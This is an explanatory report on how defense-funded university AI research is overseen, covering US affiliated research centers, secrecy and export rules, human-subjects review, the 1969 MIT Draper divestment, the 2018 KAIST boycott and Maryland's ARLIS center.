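# Safety Governance in University AI Labs That Take Defense Funding

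## How military money and oversight reach a university AI lab

Universities carry out much of the artificial intelligence (AI) research that armed forces pay for. The professors, staff scientists and graduate students who do this work answer to both a host university, which employs them or houses their laboratory, and a sponsor, the military or intelligence body that supplies the money. Their projects range from the mathematics of learning algorithms, with no particular use in mind, to software that steers drones, tracks people across camera feeds or searches for exploitable flaws in other software. In the United States, some of the most directly military work takes place at university-affiliated research centers (UARCs), which are attached to a university and have long-term ties to a Pentagon sponsor. The nearest Chinese counterpart is the state key laboratory, which is designated by the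 central government and usually belongs to a university, a research institute or a company.

Oversight here means the power of someone other than the researchers to review a project and reject, change or end it. Who holds that power depends a good deal on how the money reached the lab.

### How the money arrives

The simplest arrangement is an open grant. A military research office publishes a call for proposals, professors compete, and the winners do the work on campus with their own students. The Department of War (2026), as the US Department of Defense now calls itself, issued one such call to historically Black and tribal colleges, with proposals due by 11 August 2026. Grant holders keep their ordinary university jobs, and the sponsor has most of its influence at the start, when officials pick the topics and the winners.

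A contract with a dedicated center ties a university to the military much more closely than a grant does. The Department of Defense's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDC) and University Affiliated Research Centers* lists fifteen university affiliated research centers (UARCs), ranging from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University, founded in 1942, to the Research Institute for Tactical Autonomy at Howard University, founded in 2023 with the Air Force as sponsor. The primary sponsor approves all of a center's work and reviews the center every five years. Lincoln Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is an FFRDC, a closely related type of center with much the same sponsor control. UARCs also agree to limit their other business to avoid conflicts of interest. A center that loses its sponsor has fewer alternatives than a professor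 who loses a grant and can apply to another agency.

In China, a laboratory can draw steady support from being designated a state key laboratory. *China's State Key Laboratory System* (Weinstein, Lee and colleagues, 2022), a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, compiles a dataset of 469 such laboratories, 285 under government bodies and 184 inside companies. The Ministry of Education oversees 149, spread across dozens of universities. Most were existing research units that the state later promoted. Government funding for the system rose from an initial 1.4 billion yuan a year to 6.39 billion (about $993 million) in 2019, according to Chinese figures cited in the study. The laboratories are designed to include graduate students. A laboratory may have a few dozen permanent staff and employ dozens or even hundreds of students from its host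 university.

The title "state key laboratory" does not by itself indicate military work, and biology is the largest field in the dataset. But several of these laboratories work closely with the defense industry, and a few belong to military hospitals or defense conglomerates. China also runs a separate series of defense key laboratories under its defense science authorities.

According to Weinstein and colleagues, Chinese planners saw the US national laboratories as a driver of innovation and, from the 2000s, tried to build up the state key laboratories in a similar way. The wider hierarchy of Chinese laboratories loosely follows the American one, including its UARCs, but the Chinese national laboratories at the top differ considerably from the American ones in mission and function.

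### How secrecy rules sort the research

American policy presumes that campus research is open. The Reagan administration put this in writing in September 1985, in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), when officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting Western technology for its armed forces. A National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, had studied this leakage in 1982 and concluded that universities and open publication contributed little to it.

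The directive, formally the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results "ordinarily are published and shared broadly within the scientific community", as opposed to proprietary research, industrial development and production. It calls for the products of federally funded fundamental research to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency must use classification, the formal system of secrecy grades, and must decide whether to classify the research before awarding the money. Agencies must also periodically review their grants for potential classification, so research that starts out unrestricted may be classified later.

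An exception for restrictions that "applicable U.S. Statutes" provide leaves room for export control law. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, a commentary on the then-new directive, described academics' relief at it but also pointed to a loophole, in the text and in the cover memorandum, through which the administration could reassert control. Even so, the Department of War (2026) still uses the definition in the guidance its offices follow when they vet university proposals.

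Whether the Pentagon treats contracted research as fundamental depends partly on where the work happens. In *Contracted Fundamental Research* (2008), the Department of Defense's under secretary in charge of acquisition counted all research from the basic research budget as fundamental, whether a university or a company performs it. Applied research also counts if a university performs it on campus, except in rare cases where the project is highly likely to disclose either the performance of military systems or manufacturing methods unique and critical to defense, and the contract records the restrictions. Senior officials must personally review these exceptions. An applied project can therefore be presumed open in a campus department but not in an off-campus center.

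Three kinds of restriction apply outside the fundamental category, and a single project may fall under more than one of them.

| Status of the work | Who may see it | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental research | Anyone in the research group | The researchers, in the ordinary way |
| Controlled unclassified information: material below the level of classification that law or government policy still protects | People with an authorized purpose, on protected computers | The researchers, once the sponsor approves |
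| Export-controlled technology | US citizens and permanent residents; other people may need a government license | The researchers, unless publication would itself release controlled technical data |
| Classified information | People with a security clearance and a need to know | Nobody, outside cleared channels |

Classification limits students most, because they need a clearance to see the material and even then cannot put it in an open thesis. Export controls depend on nationality. Showing controlled technical information to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export", so one student may be free to read a file while another in the same lab may need a license. Stanford University's *Fundamental Research* (2021) interprets NSDD-189 as intended to keep fundamental research clear of deemed-export restrictions. That is largely why universities care so much about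 the "fundamental research" label.

The contract sets the limit on publishing controlled unclassified information. The DFARS's *Disclosure of Information* (2016), a standard clause from the Pentagon's contracting rules, forbids a contractor to release even unclassified information about the project without written approval from the contracting officer, the official who administers the contract. The contractor must request approval at least ten business days before the release. The ban does not apply to information already in the public domain, or to projects that the contracting officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. A project that involves "covered defense information", the contracting term for protected unclassified material, cannot get that determination. A student's freedom to publish may therefore depend on a written determination that one official made before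 the student joined.

Labs that handle such material must also meet computer security requirements. In July 2026 the Department of War (2026) suspended the next phase of its cybersecurity certification program for contractors, but kept the underlying federal standard for protecting covered defense information.

Universities have their own ways of keeping students away from restricted and classified research. Iowa State University's *Restrictions on Reporting Research Results* directs departments to keep graduate students off sponsored projects that may restrict their right to publish, unless the dean of the graduate college approves an exception. According to *MIT Panel Urges Off-Campus Sites for Classified Research*, an MIT faculty committee recommended that the university allow no classified research on campus, that no thesis research require a clearance, and that faculty who want to do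 classified work have off-campus space for it.

### Who can say no

The sponsor has the broadest power over a lab's work. Its officials can decline a proposal, attach conditions to an award or let the funding lapse, and in a UARC they must approve all work. If a contract contains the disclosure clause, they can also block a paper's publication. However, a sponsor has little reason to stop a project because it would produce a formidable weapon, since it may have funded the project for that purpose.

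A host university can decline military funding, and several have rules for doing so. Stanford University's *Openness in Research* (1969), a faculty senate policy, prohibits secrecy in research, including limits on publishing results. Under *Export Controls and Stanford’s Openness in Research Policy*, the university also declines export-controlled information for fundamental research if the access rules would disadvantage a foreign member of the group. Carnegie Mellon University's rule covers where restricted research is done without settling whether anyone should do it. The university considers such research inappropriate except in its semi-autonomous units, and sets no explicit limit on how much classified work those units may do.

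Those policies protect openness, so a project to build a better targeting algorithm satisfies them if everyone may read the results. Other rules restrict the purpose of research. The University of Louisville's *Classified or Sensitive Research* prohibits programs whose "sole or primary purpose" is to destroy human life or maliciously incapacitate people. This wording is narrow, since investigators working on image recognition or drone navigation could nearly always name some other primary purpose.

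Several outside bodies have some power over this research. Congress can restrict funding for all labs at once. For fiscal year 2026, it barred the Pentagon from funding fundamental research in collaboration with foreign institutions on the Section 1286 list, a Pentagon blacklist, though a senior official may waive the ban case by case. Government licensing offices can refuse a foreign student access to export-controlled work. Scientific conferences can reject papers, and NeurIPS, one of the largest in AI, has asked authors to address ethics in their submissions. But Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) point out in *ESR* that researchers have settled on their data, models and methods long before they submit a paper. Classified projects, and those whose sponsors withhold permission to publish, are never submitted to conferences.

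### Human-subjects review

Human-subjects review, which protects people who take part in studies, has the firmest legal footing of any review inside an American university. A committee called an institutional review board (IRB) conducts it. Under the Department of Defense version of the federal rule, the board can require changes to a study, disapprove it, or suspend or terminate its approval if the researchers break the board's requirements or a subject suffers unexpected serious harm. University officials may block an approved study, but they may not approve one without the board. The board weighs risks to participants against the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and checks consent and privacy, among other things. Under the same rule, it should not consider "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research". Suppose volunteers walk past cameras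 so that a laboratory can train a system to recognize people by their gait. The board will ask whether the volunteers agreed and how the laboratory guards the footage. It has no mandate to consider someone who took no part in the study but whom a drone later identifies by gait.

Much AI research never reaches an institutional review board. Bernstein and colleagues report that boards such as Stanford's consider projects about algorithms, rather than human behavior, outside their remit. SACHRP, a federal advisory committee, recommended in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* that boards identify and try to minimize risks to living people whom the research exposes to harm, even if they fall outside the legal definition of a subject. That would help a bystander at a drone test, but it is much less clear whether it would help the eventual target of a finished system.

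### Research security and research safety

Research security aims to keep research from leaking to foreign rivals, while research safety aims to keep what the research creates from causing harm, whoever uses it.

The Department of War's security review of grant proposals examines the researcher's connections, not what the proposed system could do. On 9 March 2026, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' bulletin *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), the department released a new version of the table its offices use to judge proposals they have selected for possible funding. Reviewers check a researcher's record on four factors: foreign talent recruitment programs, foreign funding, patents, and ties to organizations on US government blacklists. Active participation in a "malign" recruitment program rules out an award. Lesser findings, such as a recent co-author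 at a blacklisted institution, call for steps to reduce the risk but are not grounds for rejection by themselves.

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein and colleagues designed and ran, is an example of safety oversight tied to funding. A large AI institute at the university withheld grants until applicants had been through a review of their project's risks to society. Applicants wrote a short statement of those risks and how they would reduce them. A panel of faculty from fields such as computer science, medicine, philosophy and political science read the statement and could ask for changes or suggest collaborators. In the first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals and sent all of the large ones and 29% of the small ones back with comments for at least one further round. Dual use, the possibility that a technology could be used for harm as well as good, was among the panel's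 most common concerns. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced the design of their project.

That is decent evidence that early review can change research, though it comes from researchers' own accounts and from the people who built the process. The panel could only recommend against funding, and the institute made the final decision. The institute could require the review because it was giving out its own money. A professor with a Pentagon grant doesn't need that money, so a military sponsor would have to agree to a similar condition before the same method could work on defense research.

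A laboratory can easily be strong on security and weak on safety, because the checks for each cover different risks. A group with no foreign funding, no foreign co-authors and well-guarded computers could build software that chooses targets and pass every security check without anyone asking how the software fails or whom it might misidentify. A group with collaborators in a dozen countries and a thorough ethics review may be stronger on safety than on security. Security measures can also make a project less safe, since each restriction on who may see it excludes people who might have noticed a danger.

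Federal policy in 2026 covers research security in more detail than danger from the technology itself. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) aims to prevent foreign theft, diversion and exploitation of research through measures that include closer tracking of who receives federal money, automated vetting of proposals, more counterintelligence support for research centers and cybersecurity guidelines. It also calls on agencies to undo "overly risk-averse cultures" in federally funded research, by which it mostly means fear of technical failure, and to limit advisory boards to giving advice, not imposing requirements on programs. The strategy gives some attention to danger from the technology, directing agencies to assess what emerging technologies mean for national security and to consider where mutual restraint between rivals would serve American interests.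 Those assessments concern whole fields of technology, so a single campus project could go from proposal to finished system without one.

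## Academics who tried to stop military work: MIT in 1969 and KAIST in 2018

Academics have sometimes turned to pressure when no rule lets anyone stop a project because of what it would produce. In 1969, students and faculty at MIT demanded an end to weapons research at the university's missile-guidance laboratory. In 2018, AI researchers from about 30 countries refused to work with KAIST, one of South Korea's top universities, after it opened a military AI center with an arms maker. Both campaigns won concessions from the university's president. MIT gave up its laboratory, but the laboratory went on designing missile guidance. KAIST made a promise that outsiders could not easily check.

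### What the Instrumentation Laboratory built

Charles Stark Draper, an MIT engineer, founded the Instrumentation Laboratory in the early 1930s. After the Second World War it specialized in inertial guidance. Gyroscopes measure changes in a vehicle's direction and accelerometers measure changes in its speed, so a computer that knows the starting point can work out the vehicle's position without any outside signal. Because there is no radio link for an enemy to jam, the method suits nuclear missiles launched from submerged submarines. *Draper at 25*, the laboratory's own anniversary history (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 1998), describes how the Navy hired it in 1957 to design the guidance for the Polaris missile and later for its successor, Poseidon. The engineers then adapted the Polaris hardware to steer the Apollo spacecraft to the Moon. At the peak of Apollo the laboratory employed more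 than 2,000 people, half of them on NASA contracts.

MIT received $108 million from the Pentagon in 1968, more than any other American university, according to Time's *Universities*. Only $17 million of that paid for research on campus, most of it open. Most of the money went to two off-campus labs, the Instrumentation Laboratory and Lincoln Laboratory, where much of the work was classified and MIT's administrators had almost no control over which projects were chosen.

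### The protests and the review panel

On 4 March 1969, students and faculty at MIT stopped their research to protest against military work. The organizers, the Science Action Coordinating Committee, concentrated on the Poseidon missile because it could carry several warheads aimed at different targets, which they thought would speed up the arms race. In April they asked MIT's president, Howard Johnson, for a moratorium on all research related to tactical and strategic weapons. Johnson refused, but he appointed a review panel under William Pounds, dean of the management school. He accepted no new classified projects while the panel worked, though existing ones continued.

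The panel had 22 members, including radical and conservative students, laboratory staff and the linguist Noam Chomsky, a prominent opponent of the Vietnam War. Pounds recalled in an MIT oral history interview, *William F. Pounds* (2009), that the panel met for 36 days and put a transcript in every MIT library the day after each meeting. He got nearly all the members to agree that MIT should keep both laboratories by asking only what it should do, not why. Some supported this because they thought the work served the country. Others thought the work was evil but expected that, if MIT gave it up, somebody else would do it "under the cover of darkness" with less supervision.

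The panel recommended more civilian research, less secrecy and a standing committee to advise the president on individual projects. It also wanted the laboratories to refuse work on prototype weapons systems, except in a grave national emergency. Time reported that every member judged Poseidon improper for a university laboratory because it had moved beyond basic research. But they disagreed about vertical-takeoff aircraft. The majority expected such aircraft to carry passengers between cities, while Chomsky expected governments to use them against insurgents.

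The faculty voted 450 to 11 to try the recommendations. MIT's governing board accepted a policy against new commitments to design systems "intended for operational deployment as military weapons", though it still wanted MIT to advance technology with defense uses. According to The Harvard Crimson's *M. I. T. Professors Vote to Maintain Tie With Defense* (1969), Johnson also announced that MIT would not renew the laboratory's contract for Polaris and Poseidon guidance. Draper objected to the policy. He said he had nothing against a laboratory for urban problems, "but why tear down what we've already built up?" (The Harvard Crimson, *M. I. T. Lab Head Draper Retires Following Shift in Research Policy*, 1969). MIT described his departure as director as a retirement, but Draper, who later returned, told the New York Times he had been fired.

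For the 1969–70 academic year, MIT had something close to a veto over research at its two laboratories. A committee under the chemist John Sheehan, nicknamed the "Morals Committee", checked every research proposal from them against the new policy. The Instrumentation Laboratory was preparing to design the guidance for Trident, the missile after Poseidon, and MIT delayed releasing the proposal because it doubted that the project would pass. In May 1970 Johnson announced that Lincoln's programs complied with the policy but the Instrumentation Laboratory's did not, so MIT would divest the Instrumentation Laboratory, which it had renamed after Draper that January. The laboratory became a separate division of MIT in June 1970 and an independent nonprofit corporation on 1 July 1973.

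Many of the most committed protesters had opposed divestment, according to Morgan and colleagues, because they wanted to stop the weapons work or redirect it to peaceful ends. Divestment suited people who accepted weapons research but thought it didn't belong at a university.

### Did separation reduce the work?

The laboratory shrank at first. According to MIT's *Report of the President for the Academic Year 1970-1971* (1972), Draper spent $46 million that year, about 8% less than the year before, and its staff, including students, fell by about 10% to 1,714. But research spending also fell by about 8%, from $64 million to $59 million, at Lincoln, which MIT was keeping, and NASA was cutting back as Apollo wound down, so it is hard to see much effect of divestment in Draper's figures.

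MIT was not trying to shrink the laboratory either. The new board's first objective was a future "acceptable to Laboratory personnel and to the sponsors of its research". In 1971, while Draper was still legally part of MIT, the Navy made it responsible for guidance of the Trident I missile, the project that had troubled the campus reviewers a year earlier. Trident I entered service in 1979. Draper also developed the guidance technology for the Air Force's ten-warhead MX missile and then for the more accurate Trident II, which went to sea in 1990. The large staff cuts came later, when the Cold War ended and Trident II development wound down. Full-time staff fell from just over 2,000 in 1988 to 1,104 in 1995. In December 2025 the Navy added $453.9 million to Draper's contract for Trident guidance, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Navy awards $454 million D5 contract mod to Draper Lab* (2025).

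Students also kept going to Draper. In 1970–71, its first year as a separate division, MIT counted 349 students with significant educational contacts at the laboratory. Wiltshire's 1980 Harvard Crimson article, *Draper Lab Retains MIT Connection*, reported that more than 300 MIT students had worked, studied or done research there the previous year, and that a third of the directors had MIT affiliations. MIT's catalogue described the work to students as "guidance control of aerospace and marine vehicles", while Draper's annual report listed it as Trident I and cruise missiles. A student choosing a thesis project from the catalogue could easily have missed that the work was for missiles.

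MIT lost the power to refuse the laboratory's projects. Morgan and colleagues count easier decision-making, without MIT's hierarchy, among the benefits of independence. Nobody can know how large the laboratory would have become under MIT, but the evidence suggests that the change of owner had little effect on its missile work. Pounds thought so too, saying in the MIT interview that things "went on almost just the same". MIT later found the arrangement useful. In 2002, according to MIT News, the faculty committee that wanted to keep classified research off campus proposed that professors use Draper's facilities for it.

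In 1983, opponents in Cambridge tried another approach, a referendum to make the city a nuclear-free zone. The ban would have applied no matter who owned the laboratory, though Draper could still have moved elsewhere. Draper campaigned hard against the measure, MIT's president opposed it, and voters rejected it by 60% to 40%.

### The KAIST boycott

KAIST opened its Research Center for the Convergence of National Defense and Artificial Intelligence in February 2018 with Hanwha Systems as its partner. TRT World's *AI researchers end ban after S Korean university says no* described Hanwha Systems as one of South Korea's two makers of cluster munitions. Fortune (2018) said Korean news outlets had reported that the project would produce software for AI-based missiles, unmanned submarines and armed quadcopters by the end of the year.

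Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Sydney, organized the response. More than 50 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, signed the *Open Letter to Professor Sung-Chul Shin, President of KAIST* (2018). They said they would boycott every part of KAIST until its president assured them that the center would not develop autonomous weapons "lacking meaningful human control". During the boycott, they would not visit KAIST, host its visitors or contribute to any research project involving the university (Crowder, 2018).

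Shin replied within hours. He denied any intention to develop lethal autonomous weapons and promised that KAIST would do no research "counter to human dignity", including weapons without meaningful human control. Taipei Times (2018) reported that Walsh called the quick reply a success but wanted to consult the other signatories before ending the boycott. They ended it by 9 April, according to an update by Conn (2018) for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks. That was less than a week after the letter became public. South China Morning Post's *Boycott ends after South Korean university pledges to not build ‘killer robots’* carried a statement in which the researchers cited KAIST's "swift and clear commitment" and said they would collaborate with it again.

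The promise was narrow and did not rule out military AI, or even AI for weapons, as long as a person kept meaningful control, a phrase Shin's published statements did not define. This matters because a person can approve an attack without understanding why the machine chose the target. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) warns that "human-in-the-loop" is drifting toward meaning an operator who presses a "go" button with little insight into the system's reasons. The promise also covered only KAIST's own research. Shin told Times Higher Education (*Korean university warned of boycott over ‘killer robot’ fears*) that KAIST would train the center's researchers and provide consultation, which would leave Hanwha free to build what it liked with the results.

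Checking even this much would have been difficult. Shin described the center's work as logistics, unmanned navigation and pilot training. The Taipei Times report also listed command and control, large uncrewed undersea vehicles, and the tracking and recognition of objects, which has obvious uses in targeting. The Korea Times (2018) reported that KAIST had removed news of the center's opening from its website and was calling Hanwha Systems an "IT firm", although the company advertised guided weapons. The signatories could have renewed the boycott if KAIST broke its word, but they would have needed someone to tell them, and Shin's reply did not provide for outside inspection.

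There seems to be no public account of which of the center's projects went ahead afterwards, or whether the pledge changed any of them. If Shin was right that KAIST had never planned such weapons, the boycott stopped nothing and at most got KAIST to state a limit publicly. That still had some value, because a researcher at KAIST could cite the statement when objecting to a later project.

### What the pressure depends on

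Divestment requires a university that owns the laboratory and is willing to lose it, while a boycott works on a university that employs its researchers directly and cannot simply transfer the work to someone else. KAIST wanted foreign visitors and joint projects, and it could get them back with a statement that required it to change very little. That probably explains its quick response better than any change in its views. A demand to close the center or end the partnership with Hanwha would have been a much harder test of the boycott.

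Both campaigns also needed the military work to be publicly known. MIT's protesters knew about Poseidon and its multiple warheads even though much of the laboratory's work was classified. They guessed about work they knew less about, alleging that a program to build submarine rescue vehicles was a cover for new weapons, which Morgan and colleagues call inaccurate. KAIST's critics had an opening ceremony and press reports to draw on. A classified project may have neither, and its researchers may be unable to confirm or deny a rumor without breaking the law. The KAIST case gives other universities a reason to announce less, since an unannounced center is much harder to boycott.

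The conditions look even weaker in China. Simmons-Edler and colleagues note that the government has drawn major Chinese universities into AI weapons programs. Foreign scientists could refuse to visit these universities or write papers with their researchers, which would hurt some laboratories. But the United States already restricts collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list, including Chinese universities, for research security reasons. A promise about human control would not by itself remove a university from that list, so its leaders would have less to gain. A campaign inside a Chinese university would depend on students and faculty being able to object publicly to state defense policy, as those at MIT did, which is a large assumption.

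### Refusal rules and the case against them

Some German universities have adopted civil clauses, which commit them to research for civilian or peaceful purposes, so that objectors need not start a new campaign over each project. The University of Bremen adopted an early one in 1986, and dozens of universities followed. The clauses are vulnerable because governments fund and regulate the universities. North Rhine-Westphalia put a civil clause into its higher education law in 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019. Bavaria went further in 2024 by forbidding its universities to limit research to civilian use, as part of a law supporting the German armed forces.

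Bavaria's law rests on the argument, also made by MIT's defenders, that universities owe service to national defense. MIT has never abandoned that view. *In the Public Interest* (2002), the report of the MIT committee that kept classified research off campus, affirmed MIT's commitment to public service and to helping faculty meet national security needs. The argument gives a university good reason to do some military research, but not to accept every project a sponsor wants. The Pounds panel, for example, supported defense research but rejected Poseidon.

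The other defense, which Pounds heard from the radicals on his own panel, is that refusing the work sends it somewhere with less scrutiny. Draper's history partly supports this, because MIT lost its review of the laboratory's proposals when the two separated. But that review had existed for only about a year, after decades in which MIT exercised little control. MIT kept Lincoln Laboratory, by contrast, and the standing committee held four meetings on it in 1970–71, three of them to review technical programs. MIT's annual report described them as generally "helpful, stimulating, and harmonious". A later MIT committee, formed in 1986, found that the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's contested missile-defense program, was sponsoring a major part of Lincoln's work, according to MIT News. Keeping a laboratory gives a university the opportunity to scrutinize it, but how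 much universities use that opportunity today depends on their contracts with the Pentagon.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement*, propose to make refusal binding through university committees that could block the transfer or deployment of research, but not the inquiry itself or its publication. Committees would take up a case when it met a defined trigger, such as credible military integration or surveillance of marginalized groups. Affected communities would have votes, researchers could appeal, and the rules would protect objectors from retaliation.

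The proposal is specific enough to debate, but the paper offers almost no evidence that it would work. Its main support is a toy model with assumed values. The model calculates the share of harm prevented by multiplying three quantities, each between 0 and 1: how thoroughly institutions document ethical risks, how enforceable responsibility is, and how much restraint institutions show. Without a veto, enforceability is α^(n−1)/n, where n is the number of actors in the chain and α is the chance that each additional one coordinates. The default values of six actors and α = 0.95 give about 0.13. The model also assumes that competition for funding holds restraint at 0.15, so even perfect documentation prevents only about 2% of the harm. With a veto, the model sets enforceability to 1 and restraint to whatever level the veto enforces, which assumes that the veto works.

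The paper's historical precedents help less than they appear to. The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities and reports violations but cannot shut down a weapons program. Institutional review boards can stop a study, but only to protect its participants. Sahoo and colleagues themselves call for research on real veto decisions.

MIT's experience in 1969–70 is a closer test, and it shows that the model leaves out the possibility of work continuing elsewhere. The reviewers held up the Trident proposal, MIT divested the laboratory, and the same engineers supplied the Navy's guidance system. A campus veto can keep a university out of a project, but it stops the project only if the researchers and their sponsor have nowhere else to take it. Sahoo and colleagues suggest that funders could write enforceable limits into their grants, and these would apply wherever the work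 was done. For military research, the sponsor would have to accept a veto over technology it is paying to obtain.

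## How the Pentagon and the host university oversee an affiliated research center

Fifteen American universities host a University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) today, including MIT, which had earlier given up its missile-guidance laboratory. The Pentagon creates each center, sends it work and decides whether to renew its contract. The host university employs the staff and can refuse a project. Pentagon reviewers ask whether the work meets the department's needs, and university rules mostly concern whether researchers can publish it, so a dangerous AI capability could pass both checks.

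### How a center gets its status and its work

The Department of Defense's *University Affiliated Research Center (UARC) Management Plan* (2010) contains the basic rules. It stays in force until the Pentagon replaces it, and there seems to be no public successor. The title of the official in charge has changed, however. According to the department, only the under secretary for research and engineering can now establish, transfer or terminate a center.

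A military service or agency that wants a new center must show a significant need for a long-term relationship. It must also show that the center will not substantially duplicate an existing one, and that the Pentagon has planned more than $6 million a year in noncompetitive funding for the first five years. Universities normally compete for the designation, but the plan allows an exception for a university with a long history of Pentagon work and capabilities that no other university has maintained.

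The under secretary names a primary sponsor, such as the Navy, and approves the center's core competencies, the fields in which it must keep expertise available. The under secretary must also approve any later change to them, according to 2022 Pentagon slides that the National Academies published.

Once a center has its status, the Pentagon can give it contracts without competition. The Pentagon usually signs a framework contract, which sets the general terms, and then issues task orders for individual projects. If an Air Force office wants software that picks out vehicles in drone footage, for example, it defines the task, explains why the center should do it and supplies the money. A contracting office checks that the task falls within the core competencies, and the primary sponsor approves it.

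The rules favor approving proposed work. Neither the primary sponsor nor the contracting office may reject work from another part of the Pentagon "without sufficient cause", which the plan does not define. The center helps set priorities but has no stated right to refuse a task. Its university has more freedom, because the plan preserves the trustees' authority and requires the center to follow any limits the university imposes. The trustees could ban work on autonomous weapons at the center without violating the plan, though the Pentagon could then take that work elsewhere.

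Much of a center's work goes well beyond the science usually done on campus. The Department of Defense's *Engagement Guide* (2013), written for officials who might hire a center, covers work at every stage from basic research to upgrades of systems already in service. The presumption that university research is open does not apply at the later stages.

In return for funding awarded without competition and access to companies' proprietary data, the centers generally may not bid against companies for development or production contracts that draw on expertise the Pentagon paid them to build. A center that offers its capabilities to one company must make them available to all potential industrial partners on equal terms. Each center must also have a conflict-of-interest policy that covers the organization and its employees.

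### What the five-year review examines

The primary sponsor chairs the five-year review before it renews a center's main contract, and sends the findings to the under secretary, whose approval the review needs. Between them, the 2010 plan and the 2013 guide require the sponsor to examine:

- whether the core competencies are still relevant to the sponsor's mission;
- whether every assigned task fits the center's mission and competencies;
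- how well the center has performed, and whether its costs are reasonable;
- whether the center has, or could develop, conflicts of interest;
- whether its noncompetitive contracts across the Pentagon follow the plan.

The criteria do not cover hazards created by AI research or any other danger from what a center builds. A reviewer could mark a center down for poor performance if its targeting system were unreliable, but a system that worked as ordered would count in the center's favor, regardless of what it made possible. The plan lets contracts include other requirements, so a sponsor could add a hazard review, and the Pentagon has separate ethics principles for AI. But a center can pass its five-year review without anyone having assessed the dangers of its research.

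The plan does not require the sponsor to publish its findings. Even the under secretary's office may know little about a center between reviews. In 2022 GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, found that the office received five-year reviews of the Pentagon's FFRDCs, which include Lincoln Laboratory, but had no guaranteed access to the performance data that sponsors collect each year. The audit did not cover UARCs. For those centers, the plan calls for annual data on funding and staffing but does not mention safety.

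### ARLIS, a center built around intelligence and AI

The University of Maryland's Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) works for the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence and security. The university says ARLIS was founded in 2018, while the Pentagon's list of university-affiliated research centers (UARCs) gives 2017. Maryland already had a UARC, the Center for Advanced Study of Language, sponsored by the National Security Agency. ARLIS has since replaced that center on the Pentagon's list, so the university still has a UARC, but with a different sponsor and field.

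The Pentagon renewed the arrangement in May 2024 with a contract capped at $500 million, according to the University of Maryland's *UMD Awarded New Contract Worth Up to $500 Million* (2024). The contract runs for one year, and the Pentagon can extend it by up to four more. HigherGov, a company that compiles federal contract data, lists it as a noncompetitive award with a single bid. By HigherGov's count, the Pentagon had committed about $82.5 million of the $500 million.

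The staff chart in ARLIS's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) adds up to 248 people, a quarter of them new to the university. By 2025, sponsors had committed more than $360 million to ARLIS since its founding. About 100 agencies, program offices and private organizations have paid for work there. Any Pentagon contracting officer can place an order through the main contract, and ARLIS advertises that the process takes "weeks, not months".

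Most of this work involves AI. One division develops and tests AI for battle management and command and control, studies tactics against drone swarms, and tries to build a commander's intent into software agents that adapt to changing conditions. Another uses large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to create synthetic populations, simulated people whose reactions stand in for those of a real society. ARLIS also builds tools that help officials decide which documents to classify or release, and tools that sort large volumes of public data for intelligence analysts.

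Some of ARLIS's projects deal directly with AI risk. It worked with the Pentagon's chief AI office and others to develop ways to measure how AI systems affect operations in real use. It also has simulation methods for spotting risks early in a system's development. In its workshops on the ethics of using AI in critical missions, participants discussed accountability, departures from protocol and moral injury (the lasting distress of having taken part in something one believes was wrong).

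ARLIS employs people who know how to look for hazards in AI. The annual report describes them doing this for the Pentagon but doesn't mention anyone reviewing ARLIS's own projects in the same way before they begin. Such a review could matter for the synthetic populations, because a model that predicts how foreign propaganda would sway a population could also help someone design propaganda. ARLIS lists among its results both the modeling of adversary influence and an environment for testing "information operations strategies". Human-subjects review might not catch this risk, because simulated people are not research participants.

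The report gives totals for money and staff, describes the divisions and names several sponsors. It mentions no project that ARLIS or the university refused or changed because of possible harm, no findings from the sponsor's five-year review and no committee that considers the dangers of ARLIS's own work. These omissions are weak evidence about ARLIS's practices, since the report is partly an advertisement to future customers. ARLIS may have such a committee, and its website promises "the highest research and ethical standards", but the report does not show how it applies them.

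### What Maryland's own rules cover

The University System of Maryland Board of Regents' *Policy on Classified and Proprietary Work* (2017) bans classified work on every campus in the system but allows it at "off-campus sites", a term it does not define. ARLIS does its classified and unclassified research in two College Park buildings close to the main campus, according to ARLIS's *The UARC for Intelligence & Security*.

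The regents also prohibit theses that cannot be made public and contracts that would stop a university from disclosing that a project exists, who sponsors it or what kind of work it involves.

A university president can grant exceptions "in highly unusual circumstances". The president must first consider whether the project meets the institution's ethical standards, whether it serves national interests and whether it would hold back any student. The president must also make sure the faculty involved understand what unpublishable work could do to their careers. Each university reports its exceptions to the system's chancellor, who reports them to the regents every year.

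The ethical test for exceptions is the closest thing in Maryland's rules to a safety review, but it may not apply to ARLIS's classified work. Classified research at an off-campus site already complies with the policy, so on a plain reading it needs no exception. It would then not have to pass the test or appear in the yearly report. The College Park president could still apply the test to ARLIS voluntarily and refuse a project that failed it.

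Faculty have a say over restricted research on campus. In February 2017 the University of Maryland Senate voted 98 to 14 to keep allowing it case by case under tighter procedures, according to The Diamondback, the student newspaper. The lead researcher on a restricted project would need training first, administrators would compile quarterly internal reports, and a senate body called the Research Council would report on them each year. Each request has to explain how the work benefits researchers or the campus, and money alone is generally not a good enough reason, according to the criteria in the senate's *Senate Meeting Summary* (2017). A memo from the University of Maryland (2018) confirms that the research office set up a waiver process at the senate's direction.

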